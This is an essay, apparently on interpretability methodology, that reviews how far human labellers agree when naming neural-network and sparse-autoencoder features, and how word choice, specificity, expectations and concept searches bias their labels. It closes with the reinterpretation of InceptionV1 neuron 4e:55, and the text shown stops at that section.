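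Negative tests become useful when the tester picks near misses, such as a tomato for "red lantern". Klayman and Ha argue more generally for testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not they fit it. The choice of test also depends on which errors do the most harm. Someone who screens for a dangerous infection should worry most about missed cases and so should check people who tested negative. Someone who uses a feature as an alarm should, for much the same reason, check inputs that didn't activate it.

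*Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later paper on Wason's problem, adds that people can solve it rationally without seeking to disprove their hypotheses. One variation that Klayman and Ha describe made the problem much easier without changing its logic. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenters sorted sets of numbers into two named groups, DAX and MED. Participants tried even fewer sets they expected to fall outside their rule. But they now had two rules to work out, and a positive test of the MED rule was in effect a negative test of the DAX rule. A labeller could use the same method by writing one description of the passages that activate a feature and another of similar passages that don't.

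### How seldom two people choose the same word

Two labellers who agree on a concept may still name it differently, because people's word choices vary far more than most people would guess. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas where computers were used. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

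Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, puts the chance that two people choose the same name for a computer command at 7% to 18%. For getting rid of a file, people might suggest "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "lose" or "trash". Allowing as many as 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%. Searching feature labels by keyword presents the same difficulty, since an exact-word search for "lying" won't find a feature labelled "deceit".

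Psychologists have a standard measure of this variety. In a picture-naming study, many people name the same picture, and the researchers work out the H statistic from the share p of people who gave each name:

H = p₁·log₂(1/p₁) + p₂·log₂(1/p₂) + …

If everyone gives the same name, H is 0. Suppose 20 people name a picture, and 10 write "boat", 5 "ship" and 5 "vessel". The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Two new people who chose names in these proportions would give the same name 37.5% of the time.

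Unlike the share of the most popular name, H also depends on how much the other answers vary. Suppose 10 people had written "boat" and the other 10 had each written a different name. "Boat" would still have half the votes, but H would be about 2.7 bits.

H is a poor measure for feature labels unless someone first groups the answers by meaning. Labels are usually phrases, and if 20 people each word theirs differently, H reaches its maximum for a group that size, about 4.3 bits, even if they all mean boats. Grouping the phrases solves this, but the person grouping them must judge whether "boats" and "maritime transport" are the same answer, so their own concepts affect the result.

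People use the same words much more often once they talk to each other. Brennan describes experiments in which pairs of people who couldn't see each other arranged matching sets of picture cards. Two different pairs chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time, but partners within a pair soon settled on shared terms. They often kept these terms when a simpler word would have done. For example, pairs used a more specific term for a dog when the set included other dogs. After those other cards were removed, "dog" was again enough to identify the card, but pairs still used their exact earlier wording about half the time.

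People also adopt the wording of computer systems they talk to. When users asked what college someone attended and the system replied about a "school", they used the system's word at their next chance in 37% of cases when typing and 58% when speaking. They had no need to switch, because the system had already answered their question. Labellers who work in one team, or who can see a feature's existing label, will probably drift towards common wording in the same way. Their shared wording is therefore weaker evidence that they read the feature alike than shared wording from people who labelled it independently.

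### How specific a name people choose

Some of the variety in names comes from the level of detail. A picture of one piece of fruit could be "fruit", "apple" or "Granny Smith", and all three are correct. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that people strongly prefer the middle level, now known as the basic level. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, summarise three of the findings:

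- People shown a picture of a golden delicious tend to say "apple".
- They answer "Is this a chair?" faster than "Is this furniture?".
- They can list many properties of a car that vehicles in general lack, but few further properties of a sports car.

The last finding suggests an explanation. Going from "vehicle" to "car" adds a lot of information, but going from "car" to "sports car" adds little, so "car" is a good place to stop.

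A preference for the basic level acts like a prior over labels, and examples can override it. Tenenbaum describes an experiment in which people learned words of an invented language from photographs. They were unsure how broadly the word "blicket" applied after seeing one object with that name, but after seeing three dalmatians all called blickets, they took the word to mean dalmatians rather than dogs. The model that predicted their choices well had a built-in preference for basic-level concepts, which the size principle overcame after three examples.

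The level people prefer also depends on what they know. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) asked 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years' experience, to name pictures as quickly as they could. The experts gave a specific name such as "robin" or "beagle" 57% of the time for animals in their own field, and 21% of the time for the other group's animals, where they served as novices.

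After the test, Tanaka and Taylor asked everyone for the specific names of the animals outside their field, and left out the few pictures that people couldn't identify. The dog experts who said "bird" knew that the bird was a robin, but didn't think of it as a robin first. A general label on a feature may likewise come from someone who could have written a more exact one if the instructions had asked for it.

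Bird experts also used the specific name more often than dog experts did, for 74% of the birds compared with 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this is because birdwatchers practise telling species apart at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly handle, train and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked with the breeds in the pictures. Years of experience with a subject may therefore matter less than practice in making the particular distinction.

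The psychologist Roger Brown had made a related argument in 1958, that the usual name for a thing reflects the distinctions that matter to the people who use it. Calling a coin a dime treats it as equivalent to every other dime, which is what a shopper needs, since one dime buys as much as another. Few people need a separate name for each coin.

If this carries over to network features, which these experiments didn't test, a security researcher might label a feature "SQL injection" (attacking a database by typing commands into a web form) where another labeller would write "computer code". The first label is more useful if it is right, but riskier because it is a stronger claim. The feature may also respond to other kinds of code, and an expert who has the specific name ready may not check. Someone without the word may miss the pattern or describe it clumsily. Expertise therefore seems likely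 to make labels more specific, but the naming experiments don't show whether it makes them more accurate.

Unusual examples can also change how specific a name is. Tanaka and Taylor describe earlier work showing that people recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, because it looks so unlike other birds. If a feature's top-activating examples are odd members of their category, a labeller may choose the specific name even though the feature covers the whole category.

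### Different words and different concepts

Two labels can differ in wording and still describe the same concept. Some of Wason's students reworded a rejected rule without noticing that they had kept the same idea. One announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, learned that this was wrong, and then announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gave the third. For ordinary purposes, these are the same rule.

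People also use the same word for different things, which is harder to spot. Brennan reports that in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command by it only 15% of the time. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that people's concepts differed even for animals. According to Medical Xpress' *I say dog, you say chicken?* (2023), the results imply that most people you meet will not have exactly the same concept of an animal as you do. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) had earlier found in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* that people usually do not realise their concepts differ.

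Labellers are more likely to mean different things by a word such as "deception" than by a word for an animal. Two labellers might both write "deception" for a feature, then predict which of five new texts should activate it: a phishing email, a bluff at poker, plans for a surprise party, an honest mistake about a date, and a salesman hiding a fault in a car. The first labeller means any attempt to make someone believe something false, and picks every text except the honest mistake. The second means lying to someone's harm, and picks only the email and the salesman. They disagree about the bluff and the party even though they wrote the same label.

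Two other labellers might write "trying to mislead people" and "creating false beliefs on purpose", yet pick the same four texts. Anyone who compared only the wording would conclude that the first pair agreed perfectly and the second pair didn't agree at all.

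## How far human labellers agree

No single number can express how well people agree on feature labels if two people can write "deception" and mean different things by it. Published agreement figures range from 0.17 to 0.98, mostly because researchers gave people different tasks and scored the results differently. In some studies, people sorted a network's activations into groups and named the groups. In others, they described a neuron in one sentence or judged whether an existing label fitted a picture. Most of this evidence comes from networks that recognise or generate images. The few figures for language-model features come from pairs of researchers who looked at about 40 features.

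### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of inputs on which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, which is usually the case with features because most inputs have nothing to do with any given label.

Suppose two raters decide whether the label "lizard" fits each of 100 pictures. Both say yes to 4 pictures and no to 86, and each says yes to 5 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 90%, but they agree on only 4 of the 14 pictures to which at least one of them said yes. Raw agreement would also be high if both raters said no to nearly every picture without looking.

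Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the lizard pictures, the calculation has three steps.

1. Count the yes answers. There are 4 × 2 + 10 = 18 among the 200 answers, or 9%.
2. Work out how often two random answers would match at that rate. Both would be yes in 0.09² = 0.8% of cases and no in 0.91² = 82.8%, so chance agreement is about 83.6%.
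3. Put the numbers into the formula: (0.900 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

The raters achieved 39% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. With more than two raters, observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the inputs. If two of three raters say yes to a picture, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that picture is one third.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values of Cohen's kappa, a closely related measure for two raters, are acceptable above 0.6 and strong above 0.8. These thresholds should be applied with care because kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the two raters had both said yes to 45 pictures and no to 45, and again differed on 10, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The same number of disagreements gives a high kappa in one set of pictures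 and a low one in the other. Part of that difference is justified, since the raters in the first example rarely agreed that they had found a lizard. But kappas from studies with different mixtures of pictures are only roughly comparable.

### Sorting and naming the parts of a bird

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave labellers unusual freedom. They started with a network that recognises bird species in photographs. For each of 12 species, they trained a small extra network that condensed 4,096 numbers in a late layer into five features, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each photograph, they then mapped which part of the picture each feature responded to, and kept the maps for the features that contributed most to the decision.

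Five annotators sorted the maps for each species into groups that made sense to them and named the groups. They could leave out any map they found confusing. Maps from a species' different features were mixed together, so the annotators named kinds of activation rather than whole features.

The annotators largely agreed on which maps were meaningful. For most species, each annotator left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and the most common outcomes were that all five named a map or that none did. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them named.

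The researchers used a program to pair one annotator's groups with another's so that the pairs shared as many maps as possible. On average, 78% of the maps that both annotators had named fell into paired groups. The researchers then compared the names of the paired groups by two standards. The strict standard required the names to mean the same thing, as "beak" and "nose" do for a bird, while the looser one allowed one name to include the other, as "wing" includes "open wing".

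| Species | Maps in paired groups | Names mean the same | One name may include the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mallard | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Green jay | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Black-capped vireo | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

People can evidently see the same pattern and still name it differently. Annotators agreed more on how to group the vireo maps than the mallard maps, but chose equivalent names for the vireo maps much less often. Results varied even more between individual pairs of annotators. For the vireo, one pair had no equivalent names, while another pair's names were all equivalent. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that word meanings were not consistent enough between annotators to trust, although the looser relation between names was more consistent.

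The averages overstate agreement. The figure for paired groups is not corrected for chance, even though the program searches for the best possible pairing. If two annotators each split the maps at random into two equal piles, the best pairing would still cover at least half of them. The figures for names also leave out every map that fell outside the paired groups. Multiplying the two averages suggests that annotators put a map in matching groups with equivalent names only about 44% of the time.

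Annotators would probably have agreed even less if they had been asked to give each feature a single name. The researchers traced each map back to its feature and found that only 48% to 58% of the named maps, depending on the annotator, belonged to the most common group for their feature. An annotator limited to one name would have had to choose between, for example, "eye" and "wing", or find a phrase that covered both.

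### Describing a neuron in one sentence

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did ask for one description per unit, and on a much larger scale. They collected about 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons in seven image networks. The labellers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, who had first passed a test in picking the best description for two other neurons. For each neuron, three workers each saw the 15 pictures that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned 8 cents for it.

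Kappa can't measure agreement between free descriptions, because it needs a fixed list of answers. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. Even unrelated English sentences get high scores, so researchers often rescale the results to put unrelated sentences near 0 and identical ones at 1. If unrelated sentences start at 0.85, for example, a pair at 0.88 has a rescaled score of 0.2. The scores in this study are almost certainly rescaled, since one automatic labelling method in the same paper scores 0.01 to 0.03 against the human descriptions.

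Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. These are low scores, but the descriptions themselves are easier to interpret than the numbers:

| One worker | Another worker | A third worker |
|---|---|---|
| "the legs of animals" | "legs of birds and animals" | "upper portion of animal legs" |
| "objects that are in pairs" | "two of the same object next to each other" | "the edge of two round things next to each other" |
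| "brown snakes" | "long, thin objects" | "chains, poles and animals" |
| "whiskers of animals and flowers" | "items with many thin lines in a row" | "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" |

The three workers in each row saw the same pictures with the same highlighting, so the choice of examples can't explain why they differed. For the legs, the answers differ mostly in detail. For the snakes, one worker named a kind of animal, another described a shape, and the third made a list. A garden hose would fit "long, thin objects" but not "brown snakes", and a sleeping cat would fit only the list.

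The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement. Labellers were told to summarise everything in the highlighted regions, and that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. Some people respond to that by listing what they see, and others by looking for something more general. Asking for one shared property would probably have raised agreement, although people might then have agreed on the wrong property.

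The older AlexNet had the highest score, 0.27, and the much deeper ResNet152 had the lowest, 0.17, though both were trained on the same collection of scene photographs. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some networks have clearer examples than others. Vocabulary may also be part of the reason, since two workers are more likely to choose the same word when fewer words cover what people see. Workers used 297 different words for 256 neurons in an early layer of this AlexNet, and 633 for the same number in an early layer of ResNet152.

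A BERTScore of 0.25 can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.25. A kappa of 0.25 means that raters choosing between fixed answers achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A BERTScore of 0.25 means that the words of two descriptions are, on average, a quarter of the way from unrelated to identical. BERTScore depends on wording as well as concepts, so "the legs of animals" and "the heads of animals" could score higher than two differently phrased descriptions of the same thing. Low scores alone therefore don't show how often the workers had different concepts in mind.

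### Judging a label that someone else wrote

Researchers can remove the problem of word choice by giving everyone the same label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes earlier crowd studies in which workers saw a neuron's top-activating pictures with a description and rated how well the two matched. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of that paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead showed each worker a label and 15 pictures and asked them to select the pictures that contained the concept. The answers show whether people apply a label in the same way. The researchers separately compared the answers with the neuron's activations to check whether the label was right.

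The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five automatic methods supplied a label for each neuron, and three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 180 pictures per label. The researchers also tested 10 neurons with clear concepts, using ImageNet's category labels as the answer key. Nine workers judged each of 600 pictures per neuron, and three of the paper's authors judged 150 per neuron.

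| Raters | Labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, main study | Automatic labels for a vision transformer (ViT-B-16) | 0.191 |
| Workers, main study | Automatic labels for ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Workers, test | Clear ImageNet concepts, such as "lizard" | 0.395 |
| Three authors, test | The same clear concepts | 0.774 |

Carelessness is an obvious explanation for the workers' low agreement. The researchers accepted only workers with long records and high approval rates, but they paid 5 cents for a set of 15 pictures and expected each set to take about 15 seconds, or one second per picture. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, and combined several answers per picture to compensate. The authors' much higher kappa on the same ten concepts also suggests more careful raters would have agreed more.

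But carelessness doesn't easily explain why agreement fell from 0.395 in the test to 0.274 and 0.191 in the main study, since both used workers from the same marketplace. The labels were different in the main study, and people could reasonably disagree about whether one of them, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", covers a green parrot or a lawn. One automatic method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can look for in a picture. The mix of pictures had also changed, which alone can move kappa, so ambiguous labels may not account for the whole drop.

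The error rate also suggests that ambiguity matters, even for the clear concepts. If each worker independently had a 23% chance of error on every picture, two workers would both be right on 0.77² = 59% of pictures and both wrong on 0.23² = 5%, so they would agree on about 65%. Chance agreement between yes and no answers is never below 50%, so kappa would be at most (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.29. The actual kappa was 0.395. Unless nearly all the errors were of one kind, such as overlooking the concept, workers must have tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. Some pictures were probably hard to judge, and some ImageNet labels were probably wrong, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

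The figure of 0.774 comes from three authors who work together on neuron labels and know how ImageNet categorises images, so they may share conventions that an outsider would not. They also deliberately chose categories that they considered fairly unambiguous, which partly explains their agreement.

For a concept like "lizard", greater care probably explains most of the authors' advantage, since there is little room for a private convention about what a lizard is. This may not be true for "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". The authors' figure covers only the ten clear concepts, so it is a poor guide to how well experts would agree about typical automatic labels. Having careful raters from outside the team judge both kinds of label could separate the three explanations.

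### What people agree on in language-model features

Most human ratings of SAE features were meant to compare types of SAE, and their designs provide little evidence about agreement between raters. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 features from one language model and seven rated 192 from another. Raters decided whether there was an explanation for each feature's behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most strongly. They saw the features in random order and, with one exception caused by a software problem, didn't know which SAE or part of the model a feature came from. The totals imply that only one person rated each feature.

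This kind of blinding stops raters from favouring the researchers' new method, but it can't show whether a second person would have given the same answer. If a rater finds no explanation for a feature, the feature may have none, or the rater may have missed it. This uncertainty matters less when comparing two types of SAE, because a strict rater is equally strict with both, but it matters a great deal to someone relying on one feature's label.

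*Jumping Ahead* (2024) modelled its design partly on the blinded ratings by Bricken and colleagues. Five raters saw examples from the whole activation range and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. They also wrote a short explanation where they could. The answers were distributed similarly for all three types of SAE in the study. This doesn't show that the raters agreed about particular features, since two raters could each say "yes" to half of the features without choosing any of the same ones.

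In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors worked together to examine 30 features per SAE. Discussion may well have improved their judgements, but it also made it impossible to measure how far they would have agreed independently. The paper warns that raters using subjective judgement may be too confident in an explanation of a feature that responds to several things, or may miss an abstract feature that is hard to spot from the examples.

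In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between human raters directly. An automatic system described how each feature's inputs relate to its effect on the output. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats but make the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". Two researchers with experience of SAEs then rated 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores.

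The two researchers agreed well on whether an account was good enough to pass (kappa 0.826), but less on the type of link (kappa 0.576). A link could be "equivalent" (the same meaning at both ends), a "shift" (a related but different meaning, as with cats and "cute") or a "break" (no clear connection). Both raters were experienced and both figures come from the same features, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. The types are probably harder to tell apart than a pass and a fail. If a feature responds to "doctor" and promotes "hospital", one person might call both ends medical vocabulary and another might see a shift from a person to a place. With only 40 features, a few different answers would change either figure noticeably.

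Even the higher figure concerns only whether people accept an existing description. Two people who accept the same description might have written quite different ones themselves. *C²R* (2026) came closer to the full labelling task by having three annotators write explanations for 30 features and use them to predict activations, but it compared their results with a language model's.

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) evaluated features without labels. They argue that people can understand a feature without being able to describe it in a few words. In their test, a person sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. That passage comes from text that activates other features, and it has random words highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't give it away.

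The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they mostly found the same features easy and the same ones hard.

This high correlation doesn't show that the two people had the same concept in mind. Suppose the four activating passages are all polite requests in business emails, and the fifth is a football report. One person could reject the report because it isn't polite and the other because it isn't about business, and both would score a point. To tell the two concepts apart, the odd passage would have to be a near miss, such as a casual but polite note to a friend, and a randomly chosen passage rarely is. Each person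 also saw only three to five sets of passages per feature, so the scores are coarse.

The test shows that agreement on strong activations may not extend to weak ones. Average accuracy was 78% for the most strongly activating passages, 14 points above the average for the whole range. If people find the pattern harder to see in weaker examples, they will probably disagree more about whether those examples fit a label.

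It isn't clear whether people agree more when labelling SAE features than when labelling neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have directly compared the two with human participants. The high figures for SAE features come from researchers and the low ones for neurons from crowd workers, and the two groups did different tasks, so the gap between 0.826 and 0.191 doesn't show that SAEs improve agreement.

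### Words, breadth and concepts

Disagreements between two labellers fall into three kinds, depending on which inputs each label covers.

| Disagreement about | Inputs the labels cover | Example | An input that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The same | "beak" and "nose" | None |
| Breadth | One label covers everything the other does, and more | "open wing" and "wing" | A folded wing |
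| The concept itself | Each covers something the other does not | "tail" and "wing" | A picture of only the tail |

The bird study gives a rough idea of how common each kind is. Within the paired groups, names meant the same thing for 57% of the maps, including any pairs that differed only in wording. For another 41%, one name was broader and included the other. For the remaining 2%, the names either conflicted or were too vague to compare (for example, "multiple parts captured").

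Much of the disagreement about the groups themselves was also about breadth. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues let one annotator's group match several smaller groups of another's, such as "wing" matching "open wing" and "body", the share of maps in matching groups rose from 78% to 91%. Annotators may have seen different things in the remaining 9%. These figures come from five people looking at birds, whose body parts provide ready-made concepts. Disagreement about the concept itself is probably more common for abstract features of text, which have no obvious parts.

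The free descriptions of neurons differ in wording, breadth or concept. "Objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other" differ mainly in wording. "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" differ in breadth, since every brown snake is long and thin. "Long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals" are different concepts that overlap. BERTScore doesn't distinguish between these cases.

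Kappa doesn't distinguish between them either. In the lizard example, each rater said yes to five pictures that the other rejected, which suggests different concepts of a lizard or simple mistakes. If one rater had instead said yes to all ten disputed pictures and the other to none, they would have disagreed about how broad the concept is, perhaps because only one of them counted toy lizards. There would still be 18 yes answers among 200 and 10 disagreements, so Fleiss' kappa would again be 0.39. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the study publishes the individual answers.

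## What labellers' expectations do to their judgements

Labellers sometimes agree only because they all expected the same thing. Expectations can affect a label by three routes, which often occur together but need different remedies:

- Expecting a certain concept. A labeller who has just named six features for computer code glances at a seventh, sees some brackets, and writes "code".
- Knowing the hypothesis under test. A rater who knows that a study compares a new kind of SAE with an old one can guess which ratings would confirm the idea, even with nothing at stake.
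- Wanting a result. A researcher whose paper needs a deception feature has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

Labellers can reasonably use their prior beliefs about a feature, which Bayes' rule counts once, alongside the evidence. But if a belief also changes what a labeller notices in the examples, the labeller counts it twice.

### Expecting a particular concept

Loren and Jean Chapman (1967), in *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations*, studied a test in which a patient draws a person and a clinician looks for signs of the patient's problems. Clinicians largely agreed on what the signs meant. They reported, for example, that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had found no good evidence for this. The Chapmans then showed 108 students 45 drawings, each randomly paired with two statements about the problems of the person who had supposedly drawn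 it. The students reported many of the same links as the clinicians, even though the drawings and the problems were unrelated.

The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation. They attributed it to people already associating eyes with suspicion, which makes drawings that fit the association stand out. The belief weakened but persisted when the Chapmans arranged the pairs to contradict it.

*Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs* (1969) examined inkblot responses that supposedly identified gay men (psychiatry then classed homosexuality as a disorder). Research at the time supported two signs, neither of which had an obvious connection with the diagnosis. The 32 clinicians surveyed mostly reported other signs, which sounded plausible but had no support. Students given made-up cases did the same, even when the two supported signs went with the diagnosis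 every time. Expectations can therefore lead people to miss a real pattern as well as to see a false one.

Golding and Rorer (1972), in *Illusory Correlation and Subjective Judgment*, reproduced the effect and found that training did not easily remove it. The effect may be weaker for feature labels, because the students had to remember dozens of drawings, while a labeller can reread twenty passages before writing anything.

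An early guess can have a similar effect to an association learned years ago. Bruner and Potter (1964), in *Interference in Visual Recognition*, showed people photographs of common objects that slowly came into focus. Some people started from a severe blur and others from a slight one, but the focusing stopped at the same point for everyone, before the picture was sharp. People who started from the slight blur recognised more than half of the pictures. Those who started from the severe blur recognised roughly a quarter, even though they had seen everything the other group saw and more. Bruner and Potter attributed part of the difference to the difficulty of giving up wrong guesses made from poor evidence. Snodgrass and Hirshman (1991) later studied the same interference with fragmented pictures, but its cause is still less certain than the effect itself.

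If this carries over to features, a labeller who guesses after three passages and then reads seventeen more may do worse than one who sees all twenty at once. A draft label from a language model might affect the person checking it in the same way as an early guess.

Expectations affect experts too, although the best-known evidence is thin. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in ordinary casework about five years earlier. The examiners didn't know this. The researchers told them, falsely, that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this information. Three now said the prints didn't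 match, one couldn't decide, and one again called them a match.

Five people is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Dror and Charlton (2006) added that comparison in *Why Experts Make Errors*. Six examiners made 48 decisions on prints they had judged before, 24 with misleading context and 24 without it. They reversed their earlier judgement four times with the context and twice without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only two decisions.

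In *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?*, Hall and Player (2008) described a larger test that found no effect on conclusions. They gave 70 examiners the same poor-quality print, with a report describing either a forgery or a murder. About half of those who read the murder report said it had affected them, but their decisions were similar to those of the forgery group. This doesn't refute Dror's result, because a murder report raises the stakes without suggesting an answer, whereas a story about a famous false match does suggest one. A file called "deception features" also suggests an answer to the person labelling the features in it.

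### Knowing the hypothesis and wanting a result

The best measurements of how knowing a hypothesis affects judgement come from medicine. In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judged the same patients, and only one set knew who had received the treatment. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Assessors who knew who had been treated exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio. The uncertainty range was wide (4% to 57%), and the direction of the bias varied between trials.

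In the trials with enough detail to tell, this exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients. Labellers could likewise agree on nearly every feature and still bias a comparison between two SAEs, if their few doubtful judgements all favoured the same one.

A much larger study by an overlapping group, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020), compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no such effect on average. The 2012 review is better at isolating the assessor's influence because it compared assessors of the same patients, whereas the 2020 study compared different trials, which vary in many other ways. But the 2012 review covers an unusual set of trials, whose organisers may have used two sets of assessors because they were already worried about bias.

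An assessor who knows the hypothesis often wants it to be true as well, so these reviews can't separate the two routes. Murrie and colleagues (2013) came closer to isolating allegiance in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on the same two risk scales, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, especially on the scale that left more to judgement. Writing a label involves more judgement than filling in either scale.

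No published experiment appears to have manipulated labellers' expectations about network features. Researchers could do this simply by choosing 200 features at random, telling half of the labellers that the features came from a search for deception and the other half that they came from a search for politeness, and counting how many labels in each group mention deception and how many mention politeness. The size of the effect on feature labels is unknown, though the studies of drawings, prints and patients give reason to expect one.

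### Wishful names and searches for a concept

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", his term for names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs and then treated as evidence of what those parts did. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, above all the programmer. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

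SAE features already have names like G0034. The bridge feature is number 31164353, and a researcher could keep using that number until the tests were finished. McDermott's programmers named a part for what they hoped it would do before it did anything, while a labeller normally looks at examples first.

Searching for a particular concept brings the two cases closer together. A researcher who wants a deception feature starts with the word, writes deceptive and honest texts, and ranks features by how well they separate the two. The feature therefore has a name before anyone reads the passages that activate it. The researcher then judges whether the feature represents deception, whereas someone who draws a feature at random has to weigh "deception" against every other possible name.

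Searching millions of features also creates many chances for a false match. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million features became active in their sample. If each irrelevant feature had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the search by luck, about 120 would pass. Even if ten real deception features existed and all of them passed, more than nine in ten of the candidates would be false.

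Running the search again on new texts would remove these, since the chance that any of the 120 passes by chance twice is about 1 in 800. But it wouldn't remove a feature that responds to something most deceptive texts contain, such as the word "secret" or a character's private thoughts. That feature would pass every time, as the "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues tested would have.

Searching is still the only practical way to find one feature among millions, and nobody should give it up. A cheap check is to mix the candidate with unrelated features and hand them all to a labeller who doesn't know what the search was for. If that person also writes "deception", the label has some support beyond the wish that produced it. (The check won't catch the "secret" feature if every passage on display is deceptive.)

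Searching for a concept also can't show how common or important it is in the model. Finding three deception features in a random sample of a thousand gives a rough estimate of how common they are, but finding three by looking for them does not.

### The neuron for cats and cars

In October 2026 a researcher withdrew his own interpretation of neuron 4e:55, a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered and rejected the idea that these things share some subtle property. Their main evidence was feature visualisation, a technique in which a program adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

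The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, where one neuron has several unrelated meanings, and introductions still use it. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron ended up with two unrelated features by chance. Examples like this helped persuade researchers to look for directions with SAEs instead of interpreting neurons one by one.

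Nick Cammarata, the second author of the 2020 article, now argues that he and others misread the evidence and that the neuron detects a V shape. He presents this as a working hypothesis in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that pointed fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

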